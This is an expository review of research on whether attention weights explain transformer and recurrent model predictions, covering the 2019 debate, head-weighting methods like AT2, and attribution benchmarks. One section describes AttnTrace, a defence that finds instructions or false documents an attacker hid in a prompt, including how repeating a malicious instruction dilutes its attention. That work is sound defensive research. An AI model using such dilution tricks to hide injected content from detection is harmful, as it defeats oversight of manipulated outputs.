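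Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads tended to have more influence on later sentences in the resampling test. The correlation was weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.22, which leaves about 95% of the variation in the ranks unexplained. Sentences that make a plan or express doubt scored high on both measures, while routine calculations scored low. Removing receiver heads also reduced accuracy more than removing heads at random.

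The two interventions agree little better with each other. Suppression and resampling had a rank correlation of 0.20 over pairs of sentences, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. This is partly because suppression is meant to measure the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling also includes indirect effects, such as a change of plan that leads to entirely different calculations. Resampling is also noisy, and suppression can push the model into states that never occur in normal use. Some of the disagreement between attention and influence may therefore come from the measure of influence.

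Bogdan and colleagues selected their receiver heads for how sharply they focus, so the 0.22 figure doesn't apply to a plain average over all 1,920 heads in the model. It comes from 20 solutions by one model, although they also report results for other reasoning models. A sentence that these heads attend to is a reasonable candidate for an influential one, and an analyst can test its influence by resampling or suppression.

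## The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, claimed that attention weights mostly don't explain a model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that part of the evidence didn't support such a broad claim.

Both papers studied text classifiers much simpler than a transformer. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, processes a text one word at a time and updates a vector at each step. A BiLSTM does this in both directions, so each word's vector also reflects the words around it. A single attention step then assigns one weight to each vector, and the classifier receives only the weighted sum. There are no heads or layers to average, so the dispute is about whether a single set of weights can explain an output.

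### Two conditions for an explanation

Suppose a model calls a film review negative and gives its highest attention weight to "waste". An analyst concludes that "waste" is largely responsible for the prediction. Jain and Wallace argue that if this explanation is faithful, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should have led to a different prediction. If different weights would have led to the same prediction, they explain it equally well.

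They tested both conditions on tasks that included judging sentiment, sorting news by topic, finding diagnoses in hospital records, answering questions, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For the first condition, they compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. The table shows Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.37 means that about 68% of pairs are in the same order. Ranges in the table cover the classes in a task.

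| Task | Gradients, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradients, words processed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI (questions that need two facts) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
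| SNLI (inference) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

For the last column, they replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word on its own, and agreement was much higher on every task. They suspect the BiLSTM is the problem, because the vector at a word can hold information from any other word, while the analyst reads the weight on that vector as if it belonged to that word alone. The premise that a position in a transformer still stands for its token has the same weakness.

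A long text contains many irrelevant words, and ranking them arbitrarily could lower the correlation between attention and other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but argue that the same noise should affect comparisons between those other measures just as much. They found that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, although SNLI was an exception for leave-one-out.

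To test the second condition, they kept the trained model and its word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the output. For the review with "waste", the model's original output was 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the median change over 100 shuffles was 0.006. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In the same review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the output essentially unchanged. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and at most 0.69. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum.

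The main exception was the records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic. Shuffling the attention weights for these records changed the prediction a lot, and the search for alternative weights found only ones fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in such records are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the model needs to attend to them.

### One explanation among several

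Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing and directed their criticism at the second condition. Their first objection is that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. If a review contains both "waste" and "terrible", and either is enough for a negative verdict, an explanation that highlights one of them is still correct. Alternatives are also easy to find in a binary task. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search can adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number. (Brunner and colleagues found similar freedom within a transformer head.)

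Jain and Wallace had considered this possibility and answered that a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations. The objection is also stronger for "terrible" than for "was". "Was" gives no reason to call a film bad, so attention to it can produce the right output only if its vector holds information from elsewhere in the review. Highlighting "was" would then correctly identify the position the model used but mislead a reader about which words mattered.

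The second objection is that weights don't exist apart from the model that computes them. The attention step learned its parameters together with the rest of the network, and Jain and Wallace bypassed it by inserting weights from outside. They also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so their results don't show that any single model would produce such weights for a whole dataset. Jain and Wallace noted that the attention step might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

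### Four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of whether attention is informative in a particular model. In the first, they trained models whose attention weights were always equal and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped the last two datasets because changing a model's attention weights can't reveal much about attention as an explanation if the model does as well without learned attention.

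The second test measures how much weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were similar across models on SST, a set of short film reviews, but differed considerably for patients without diabetes. This makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for these patients.

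For the third test, they built a simple classifier that processes each word separately and gave it fixed attention weights from another source. If the BiLSTM's attention weights pick out informative words, those weights should help a classifier that has no access to context. The last row of the table uses weights from the fourth test, in which they trained a new BiLSTM to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this training produces one complete model that computes its own weights for every text.

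| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the BiLSTM trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than equal weights on all four datasets, and more than weights the classifier learned for itself. This is good evidence that ordinary training directs attention to informative words. But the test measures how useful the words are for the task, which is not quite the same as whether the BiLSTM relied on them.

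In the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter could train models that matched the original F1 scores while their attention weights differed from the originals by 0.41 to 0.51 on average. Models whose weights differed more usually matched the original predictions less closely, and Jain and Wallace's separate searches had made the weights seem much freer to change than they were. Still, Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that their results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

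The IMDB results in "Attention is not not Explanation" support Jain and Wallace more than the paper's tone suggests. At the setting used in the table, the new BiLSTM's attention weights had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original model's, close to the maximum of 0.69, yet its F1 score was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. A simple classifier that processes each word separately scored 0.700 with these weights and 0.863 with equal weights. The new BiLSTM therefore classified reviews well while attending to words that carry little sentiment on their own, which it could do by moving information between positions before the attention step. Because it computes its own weights, the objection that Jain and Wallace inserted weights into an already trained model doesn't apply. But it was trained to behave this way, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to the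 same result.

### How many items decide a prediction

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention to an easier standard. They asked only whether the weights identify the important vectors among those the attention step receives, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, choosing among five or ten possible answers.

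In models that attend to whole sentences at the last step, researchers compared removing the sentence with the highest attention weight and removing a random one. In 84 to 90% of the test texts, neither removal changed the model's decision. When only one of them did, it was usually the removal of the highest-weighted sentence, so the weights carried some information about importance.

They then removed items one at a time, from highest to lowest weight, until the decision changed. If the weights identify the reasons for a decision, it should change after few removals, and removing items in any other order should not change it sooner. They also tried ranking items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. The invented example below shows how the two orders can differ. In it, the model answers "yes" if the weighted sum of the scores is positive.

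| Item | Weight | Score | Weight times score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.1 | −4.0 | −0.40 |

The sum is 0.55, so the answer is "yes". Removing A and then B leaves 0.20, and only the third removal, C, makes the sum negative. The gradient with respect to each weight is the item's score, so an analyst who follows the gradients removes C first. The sum then drops to −0.05, and one removal is enough. (Rescaling the remaining weights doesn't change the sign.)

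Serrano and Smith removed items in order of gradient or attention weight until the model's decision changed. In all 16 models with a layer that mixes neighbouring words, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In 10 of these models, it needed fewer in more than half of all texts. Ordering items by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often reduced the number a little further. Removing items by attention weight still usually changed the decision sooner than removing them at random, so Serrano and Smith call attention a noisy predictor of importance.

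Whichever order they removed items in, Serrano and Smith often had to remove many before the model's decision changed, especially in recurrent models that attend to hundreds of words. They think that the recurrent layer, which reads the text in both directions, spreads the evidence over many positions. When they replaced it with a layer in which each word can draw on only a few neighbours, decisions changed after far fewer removals. With no mixing between words, even fewer were needed, and attention weights ranked items about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with the correlations that Jain and Wallace found, although the two papers tested the weights differently. Mixing information between words before the attention step therefore probably causes much of the gap between attention and importance.

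### Tasks that need attention

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues argue in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) that the earlier papers drew general conclusions from tasks where attention hardly matters. When a classifier reads a single text, its query is the same for every text, so each word's score depends only on that word's vector, and attention works like a gate that lets some words through more than others. In a task with two texts, the weights on one text also depend on the other, and in translation they depend on what the model has written so far.

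They trained recurrent models with learned attention and with equal weights. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for translation, where it shows BLEU.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 83.4 | 82.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| SNLI (inference) | 75.7 | 33.9 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 63.4 | 32.6 |
| Multi30k (English–German translation) | 31.3 | 20.9 |

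Equal weights reduced accuracy by 1 point or less on film reviews, but on inference they reduced it to about a third, which is chance level with three equally common answers. The drop on inference occurs because the classifier receives a weighted sum of the words in the first sentence, and the second sentence can affect that sum only by changing the weights. Equal weights therefore prevent the second sentence from having any effect. The result proves that the weights as a whole are essential in this model, but not that the words with the highest weights are the important ones.

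The correlations from Jain and Wallace make that further step doubtful. In their inference and question-answering models, the second text also acts only through the weights, yet attention agreed with gradients no better there than on film reviews. The tau was about 0.4 for inference and 0.2 for questions about news.

Vashishth and colleagues also showed people the three highest-weighted words in 100 texts per task and asked whether these words were relevant to the prediction. They repeated this with 100 texts whose weights they had shuffled. People judged the top words under the original weights relevant in 84% of cases for film reviews and 98.5% for simple questions from bAbI. Shuffling the weights reduced the share of correct predictions from 91% to 84% for reviews, but from 98% to 24% for the questions. On reviews, then, attention was more plausible than faithful as an explanation, because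 it mostly looked convincing even though the predictions barely depended on it.

### From one set of weights to many heads

Most of these experiments don't transfer directly to transformers. In the recurrent classifiers, everything the output depends on passes through one weighted sum. In a transformer, content can also stay in the residual stream or pass through another head or layer. Serrano and Smith say that attention with several heads, or attention between all pairs of positions, might behave differently.

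The objection about mixing applies even more strongly to transformers, because they mix positions again in every layer. The argument about tasks that don't need attention applies less well. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled attention weights in BERT and in a translation transformer, and performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including classifying single texts. They attribute this to each position's query depending on its token, which means the weights no longer act as a simple gate. But Hassid and colleagues replaced BERT's weights with fixed averages and found a much smaller loss in performance. Fixed averages preserve patterns that shuffling destroys, such as attending to the previous token. Much of the damage from shuffling may therefore come from losing these patterns, in which case the damage is weak evidence that the weights link particular words.

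Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, bridge part of this gap with mathematics. They study a classifier with one layer of several heads, which is simple enough to write explanations as exact or approximate formulas. A special marker attends to the text, and a linear layer turns what the heads copy into a score. Let $s_t^{(h)}$ be the score that token $t$ would produce through head $h$ if it received all of the head's attention. With $H$ heads, the output is

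$$f = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\sum_{t} A_t^{(h)} s_t^{(h)}$$

where $A_t^{(h)}$ is the attention weight from the marker to token $t$. Averaged attention keeps the weights and discards the scores. In this invented example with two heads, a positive output means a favourable review:

| Token | Weights | Mean weight | Scores | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| popular | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4 | 1, −1 | 0.1 |
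| questionable | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 | −2, −4 | −0.7 |

Lopardo and colleagues show a trained classifier with two attention heads in which both the mean and the maximum weight over heads rank "popular" as the most important word. Gradient methods and a method based on removing words disagree with this ranking. The mean weight of "popular" is twice that of "questionable", but its contributions through the two heads nearly cancel, while "questionable" pushes the classifier strongly towards a negative verdict.

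Gradients take the scores into account. For the vector $e_t$ with which token $t$ enters the layer, the gradient of the output is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} A_t^{(h)}\left[\left(W_\ell^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\right)^\top + \frac{s_t^{(h)} - \bar{s}^{(h)}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\left(W_K^{(h)}\right)^\top q^{(h)}\right]$$

Here $W_\ell^{(h)}$ is the part of the final layer that reads head $h$, $q^{(h)}$ is the marker's query, and $\bar{s}^{(h)}$ is the head's total output. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the content the head copies while its attention weights stay fixed. The second is the effect of changing the token's key, which shifts attention towards or away from the token. The second term matters only if the token's score differs from $\bar{s}^{(h)}$.

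Averaging across heads adds to the problem. With one head, the first term of the formula is each token's weight times a vector that is the same for every token, so the term's length ranks tokens exactly as attention does. With several heads, each head's weight multiplies a different vector, and these vectors can reinforce or cancel one another. The average weight then no longer determines the ranking, even in a model with no earlier layers to mix the tokens.

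LIME, the method based on removing words, replaces random sets of words with a blank, records the outputs and fits a linear function with one coefficient per word. Lopardo and colleagues prove that a word's coefficient is approximately proportional to

$$\sum_h \left(A_t^{(h)} s_t^{(h)} - A_{\text{blank},t}^{(h)} s_{\text{blank},t}^{(h)}\right)$$

which compares what the word contributes with what a blank would contribute in its place. A word with high attention gets a coefficient near zero if later parts of the model ignore its content or if a blank would contribute the same. The proof assumes that no word occurs twice and that the text is short compared with the model's maximum length, so that removing words hardly affects the total in the softmax. In their experiments, the approximation also worked for texts with repeated words.

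The model has no residual stream, no feed-forward part and only one layer, so the formulas don't describe BERT or GPT-2. Lopardo and colleagues also trained a classifier with six layers of six heads. For one negative review, the first layer's averaged attention had a correlation of −0.42 with LIME's coefficients and 0.67 with their absolute values. Averaged attention was thus a fair guide to how much a word mattered but not to the direction of its effect. This result comes from a single review and from the first layer, where positions still mostly represent their own tokens.

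### Measuring the input instead

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question why anyone uses attention to explain a model's predictions. Researchers in the debate usually want to know which input words mattered most, and the explanation is usually meant for a model developer, who needs it to be faithful more than plausible. Gradient methods, relevance propagation and removing words address this question directly. They usually follow the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step, at which each vector may already mix information from several tokens. Researchers even check attention against gradients, which raises the question of why they don't use the gradients instead.

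Convenience is a poor reason to use attention weights as explanations, because computing a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also note that researchers can train models to rely on tokens that get little attention. They add that even in translation, where attention matters most, gradient methods recover word alignments better than attention does.

The gradient of the output with respect to a word's vector can be used in two ways. Its length measures sensitivity, which is how much a small change in the vector would alter the output. Its product with the vector measures saliency, which is how much the word as it stands contributed to the output. In a linear model that computes 3 × the first input + the second, the output is more sensitive to the first input. But if the inputs are 0.1 and 2, the second contributes more to the output (2, compared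 with 0.3).

Bastings and Filippova's argument is strong for questions about single tokens but weaker for questions about pairs. Separate scores for "keys", "cabinet" and "are" don't show which words the model combined. They acknowledge that one score per token explains a prediction only in a narrow sense, and they mention methods that score pairwise interactions. They also note that removing words creates unusual inputs and that some gradient methods are unreliable. They still think it is worth studying what attention heads do, as long as researchers don't present the weights as measures of the input words' importance.

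Disagreement between explanation methods is hard to interpret. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared such methods on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT. According to Lopardo and colleagues, it concludes that agreement with another method cannot be used to test an explanation unless the right answer is known. This undermines the first condition, which both sides had accepted in 2019. It weakens the leave-one-out results less, because they record real changes in the output. A method meant to find influential words should predict such changes, even if the altered texts are unusual.

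### Later positions

*Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey by Bibal and colleagues, reviews the papers that followed the original exchange. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the survey argues that whether attention is explanation depends heavily on the task, and that attention is better suited to questions about syntax. The evidence for syntax includes the specialized attention heads that Clark and colleagues found in BERT. However, a weight that matches a grammatical relation doesn't explain why a model gave a particular answer.

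Naim and Asher go further, arguing that the formal case against attention weights is mistaken. They modify the weights to remove parts that have no effect, and argue that the modified weights provide minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output in tasks that require context. Even if they are right, their claim is about these modified weights, not the plain weights that analysts average.

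More recent work gives attention a smaller role. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) accept that attention weights don't directly determine outputs, but argue that an explanation should still use the mechanisms known to be central to a model, a property they call architectural faithfulness. They therefore multiply each weight by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that weight, set negative gradients to zero and average the products over all heads and layers.

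Eggen and colleagues then use Shapley values to turn these averages into scores for single tokens. In the first of their three versions, the value of a set of tokens is the sum of the products from the classification marker to each token in the set. Each token adds the same amount regardless of which other tokens are in the set, so its Shapley value is simply its own product. Any improvement over plain attention in this version must therefore come from the gradients. They also recognize that their scores reflect the model only as well as this simplified calculation does. Scores based on a central mechanism are therefore not guaranteed to be faithful in the usual sense.

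Kadem and Zheng, writing in January 2026, classify attention maps among methods that observe correlations in a trained model, rather than methods that work out how it computes its answers. They consider the maps useful for generating hypotheses, which researchers must then test with interventions such as ablation. They suggest the maps were so persuasive because a recurrent network's internal state is hard to read, while attention weights connect one visible word to another and resemble the way people read. In their account, the discovery of heads that follow grammatical relations then strengthened the impression that the weights show how a model processes language.

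## Learning which heads to trust

An average counts every head equally, so it can fail even when some heads carry a clear signal. If equal weighting is the main problem, giving each head its own weight should help.

The plain mean can work well on some models. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores the parts of a prompt by their influence on a statement the model wrote. One of its baselines averages the attention weights over all heads and layers, then sums them over every token of a source and every token of the statement. This baseline did better than the other attention-based methods in the comparison, including rollout. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that for some models it came close to methods that use many ablations, but for others it was highly inaccurate. An analyst who has checked it on one model therefore can't assume that it works on another.

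### One coefficient per head

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' own method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), gives each head a learned coefficient. The score of a source $s$, which can be a token, a sentence or a passage, is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\, a^{(l,h)}_s$$

where $a^{(l,h)}_s$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives the source, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. If all the coefficients $\theta_{lh}$ are equal and positive, the method ranks sources exactly as averaged attention does. Training starts from equal coefficients, so any gain over the mean comes from what it learns about the heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them.

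Coefficients can be negative, which allows one head to correct another. In this invented example, the opening sentence of a prompt contains an attention sink:

| Attention to | Head 1 | Head 2 | Mean | 2 × head 2 − head 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with the answer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Opening sentence | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The mean ranks the opening sentence first. Ignoring head 1 would put the right sentence first but leave the opening sentence close behind, at 0.4. Subtracting head 1 removes the sink's share and barely affects the rest.

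To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues masked random sets of sources, giving each source a one-in-two chance of being masked, by blocking attention to them in every head and layer. They then measured how likely the model still was to write its original response. The method predicts the result of each mask by adding up the scores of the remaining sources. Training adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between these sums and the measured results.

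They converted each probability $p$ to log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, before computing the correlation. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is then a change of 2.4, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.46 is only 0.4. The coefficients were fitted using a correlation, which stays the same if every coefficient is doubled, so the scores show which sources matter more than others, but not how far the probability would fall without them.

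Training AT2 took about 64,000 runs of the model, with 32 masks for each of 2,000 examples. Methods that fit a separate set of scores to every response need at least 32 runs per response for similar accuracy, so they reach the same total after about 2,000 responses, or after about 250 if they use 256 runs per response. Once trained, AT2 scores a response in less than half the time of a single run, even when the software hasn't stored the attention weights and AT2 has to compute them again.

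### How much the coefficients improve on the mean

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. The models summarized news articles and answered three sets of questions from documents. They also tested AT2 on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, where the sources included the model's own reasoning text. They measured the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score on 400 new examples from each dataset.

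AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient method, and did about as well as fitting scores separately to each response using many ablations. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention performed poorly. AT2 uses the same attention weights as averaged attention, so the weights in Phi-3.5-mini must contain information about influence that averaging loses.

The learned coefficients suggest a reason. In Phi-3.5-mini, the largest coefficients belong mostly to heads in the middle layers, while in the other two models they are spread more evenly across layers. A mean over all layers of Phi-3.5-mini may therefore come largely from heads whose attention weights are poor indicators of influence.

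Two randomly chosen news summaries illustrate the difference between models. For a Llama summary about a gambling firm, averaged attention and AT2 picked out nearly the same passages about the firm's football deals and suspended licence. For a Phi summary about a religious-freedom law in Indiana, AT2 picked out passages about White House criticism and travel bans, which the summary mentions, while averaged attention favoured scattered phrases such as "end of the week". These examples only show that AT2's choices look sensible, so the ablation results are better evidence.

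Those results favour AT2 in one respect, because the test measures the effects of ablations, which AT2 was trained to predict and the gradient method was not. However, the test examples were not used in training, and coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 also worked when the sources were whole sentences, although it was trained only on single tokens.

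An experiment on answer quality depends less on this overlap. HotpotQA contains questions whose answers require two passages, mixed in with irrelevant ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. Over 4,000 questions, AT2 improved the answers more than averaged attention or scores fitted to each response with 32 ablations did. But better answers are not quite a test of faithfulness, because if the model's first answer relied on an irrelevant passage, a faithful method would give that passage a high score and keep it.

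In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to models that reason about images. They divided each image into regions, such as an object or a block of text, and averaged each head's attention from a step of the model's reasoning to each region. They then learned one weight per head from 2,000 examples with 32 random masks each, which took about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. The table shows results for two of their four models, averaged over five kinds of task. Higher is better in every column.

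| Method | Datamodeling score, Qwen3-VL-8B | Top-5 drop, Qwen3-VL-8B | Datamodeling score, GLM-4.1V-9B | Top-5 drop, GLM-4.1V-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradients of the pixels | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
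| Learned head weights | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Random scores reach 0.31, probably because they are all positive. A mask that keeps more regions then has a higher predicted sum, and the response is usually more likely under that mask too. Averaged attention scores only about 0.1 higher than random, while learned weights score about 0.4 higher. The top-5 drop shows a similar gap. In Qwen, removing the five regions with the highest averaged attention divides the response's probability by about 1.3, while removing the five that the learned weights rank highest divides it by about 2.7.

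The learned weights perform at most slightly better than AttnLRP and the activation maps, but they are far faster. On Qwen, they take 0.024 seconds per ten tokens, compared with 2.60 for AttnLRP. Kang, Han and colleagues also tried replacing the weighted sum with deeper networks, which were no more accurate. For these models, one weight per head seems to be enough to capture most of the information about influence in the attention weights.

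### Passages that compete for attention

Weighting the heads doesn't solve every problem with long prompts. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tries to find passages that an attacker has hidden in a prompt to change the model's answer. It gives two reasons, both unrelated to the heads, why a plain average over a long text is noisy.

First, only a few tokens in an important passage attract much attention, so averaging over all its tokens can make it look unimportant. Suppose five tokens of a 100-token passage each receive a weight of 0.01 and the other 95 each receive 0.0001. The passage averages about 0.0006, the same as an unimportant passage in which every token receives 0.0006. Averaging only the five highest weights in each passage gives 0.01 for the important passage and 0.0006 for the unimportant one.

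The tokens with high weights are often full stops, and Wang, Geng and colleagues suspect that the model uses them to collect information from the sentence. This complicates the advice to drop attention sinks before averaging, because a full stop, unlike a start marker, can hold content from the words before it. Discarding its weight could remove the best evidence about the passage.

The second reason is that passages with the same effect split a head's attention between them. Suppose a malicious instruction receives 0.6 of the attention when it occurs once. The attacker then inserts it ten times in place of irrelevant text, and each copy has the same softmax score as before. If the rest of the text keeps its original total in the softmax denominator, each copy receives only about 0.09. Each copy looks less important, although together they determine the answer.

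*AttnTrace* therefore averages the five highest token weights in each passage, and repeats this on 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the passages. If 5 of 50 passages are malicious, a subset contains two of them on average, so fewer malicious passages share the attention. The table shows the share of the five top-ranked passages that were malicious, for Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker hides an instruction in the first three datasets and plants false documents in the last three.

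| Dataset | Plain average | AT2 | *AttnTrace* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| QMSum | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| NQ | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| MS MARCO | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

AT2 beats the plain average on hidden instructions but falls well below it on false documents. Wang and colleagues suggest that the coefficients don't carry over to every task, and that competing passages dilute AT2's scores too. Passage length may also explain the result. Every passage in the first three datasets has 100 words, but those in the other three come from a database and may differ in length. AT2 adds up the attention over a passage's tokens, which favours long passages, while the plain average here divides by the number of tokens. If the false documents were shorter than the real ones, AT2 would rank them too low whatever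 its coefficients were.

These figures also don't measure influence in the usual sense. The test counts every planted passage as a correct answer, even if one copy alone would have changed the output. Removing passages one at a time gives a precision of only 0.17 to 0.34, because the other copies still produce the same answer.

Wang, Geng and colleagues couldn't read GPT-5's attention weights, so they used Llama-3.1-8B to trace the answers GPT-5 wrote. Precision was 0.68, compared with 0.69 for answers Llama wrote itself. A method can therefore do well on this test without access to the model that produced the answer. It finds passages that could have led to the output, which is what someone investigating an attack needs, but it doesn't establish how the original model used them.

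### Coefficients that belong to one model

Learned coefficients apply only to the model they describe. Head 4 of layer 19 in Phi-3.5-mini is useful for finding the numbers behind an answer about football scores, but the head with the same label in Llama may do something unrelated. The AT2 Python package on PyPI therefore offers ready-made coefficients for particular models. Anyone who uses another model has to repeat the ablations, and training a model further could make its old coefficients less accurate.

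In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by computing each head's contribution directly. In models that take images and text, they multiply each attention weight by the corresponding transformed value vector and measure how far the result points in the direction of the attention layer's total output. They add these amounts over the heads, set negative totals to zero and average over the layers.

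In the earlier example, three tokens contributed the vectors (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1), with a sum of (1, 1). Their lengths along the direction of the sum are 2.12, −1.41 and 0.71. The second token therefore gets zero, and the first ranks highest because it contributes most to the output. Adding over the heads before discarding negative values also allows two heads with opposite effects to cancel. (The full method first subtracts the average vector of all image tokens or all text tokens, so that a token scores only for what distinguishes it from others of its kind.)

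The method then adds up all direct and indirect paths through the text the model has written. In one example, the evidence for an answer was an image patch showing an officer's cap. The patch ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution and 51st by the single strongest path. Adding up all paths raised it to 2nd, because the model had used the cap in many small steps of its written reasoning.

On the benchmark MMStar, Yuan and colleagues removed image and text tokens in order of the tokens' scores and tracked the likelihood of the original response. The area under the curve, which is smaller when the likelihood falls sooner, was 0.273 for rollout, 0.219 for AttnLRP and 0.180 for their method. They didn't compare their method with AT2, so it is unclear whether measuring the content that heads copy works better than learning how much to trust each head.

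### Good predictions of influence without interaction

AT2 predicts how sources affect the output, but its scores can't show that the output depends on two sources jointly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights miss the effects of interactions between tokens. The linear fit misses them too, as the three invented cases from the discussion of interaction effects show. The last column gives each token's coefficient in the best linear fit when each token is present half of the time, independently of the other.

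| Case | Both | Only one | Neither | Interaction | Coefficient of each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works only with the other | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Each adds its own amount | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Either one is enough | 5 | 5 | 1 | −4 | 2 |

In the first case, adding a token raises the output by 4 if the other is present and by 0 if it isn't, which averages 2. In the third case the two numbers are reversed, so the average is again 2. A method that predicts these coefficients perfectly would give the two tokens the same scores in all three cases. High scores for "keys" and "cabinet" would therefore show that both affect the response, but not that the model relates them to each other.

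Another difficulty, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention, is that attention helps produce the whole distribution over possible next tokens, not just the token the model writes. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" a probability of 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both. A score based on attention would then attribute a response that says "cat" partly to the evidence for "dog".

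### Fitting the weights to an outside standard

Researchers can also fit the head weights to a standard other than the model's output, such as human judgments, grammar or physical measurements. The result then depends on what that standard measures.

Mihaila (2026, *Learning to Explain*) trained a small network, with 417 parameters, to predict which words people consider important for a classification. For each token, the network takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer as input: the weights from the classification marker to the token and from the token to the marker, in each of the 12 heads. People supplied the training labels for hate speech. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied most of those for film reviews and grammaticality judgements, although two people independently labelled each of the test sets.

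Mihaila trained the network on two tasks and tested it on the third. The F1 score measures how closely its results match the words people marked.

| Test task | Learned network | Best of 13 other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | 0.468 | 0.356 |
| Hate speech | 0.473 | 0.396 |
| Film reviews | 0.398 | 0.350 |

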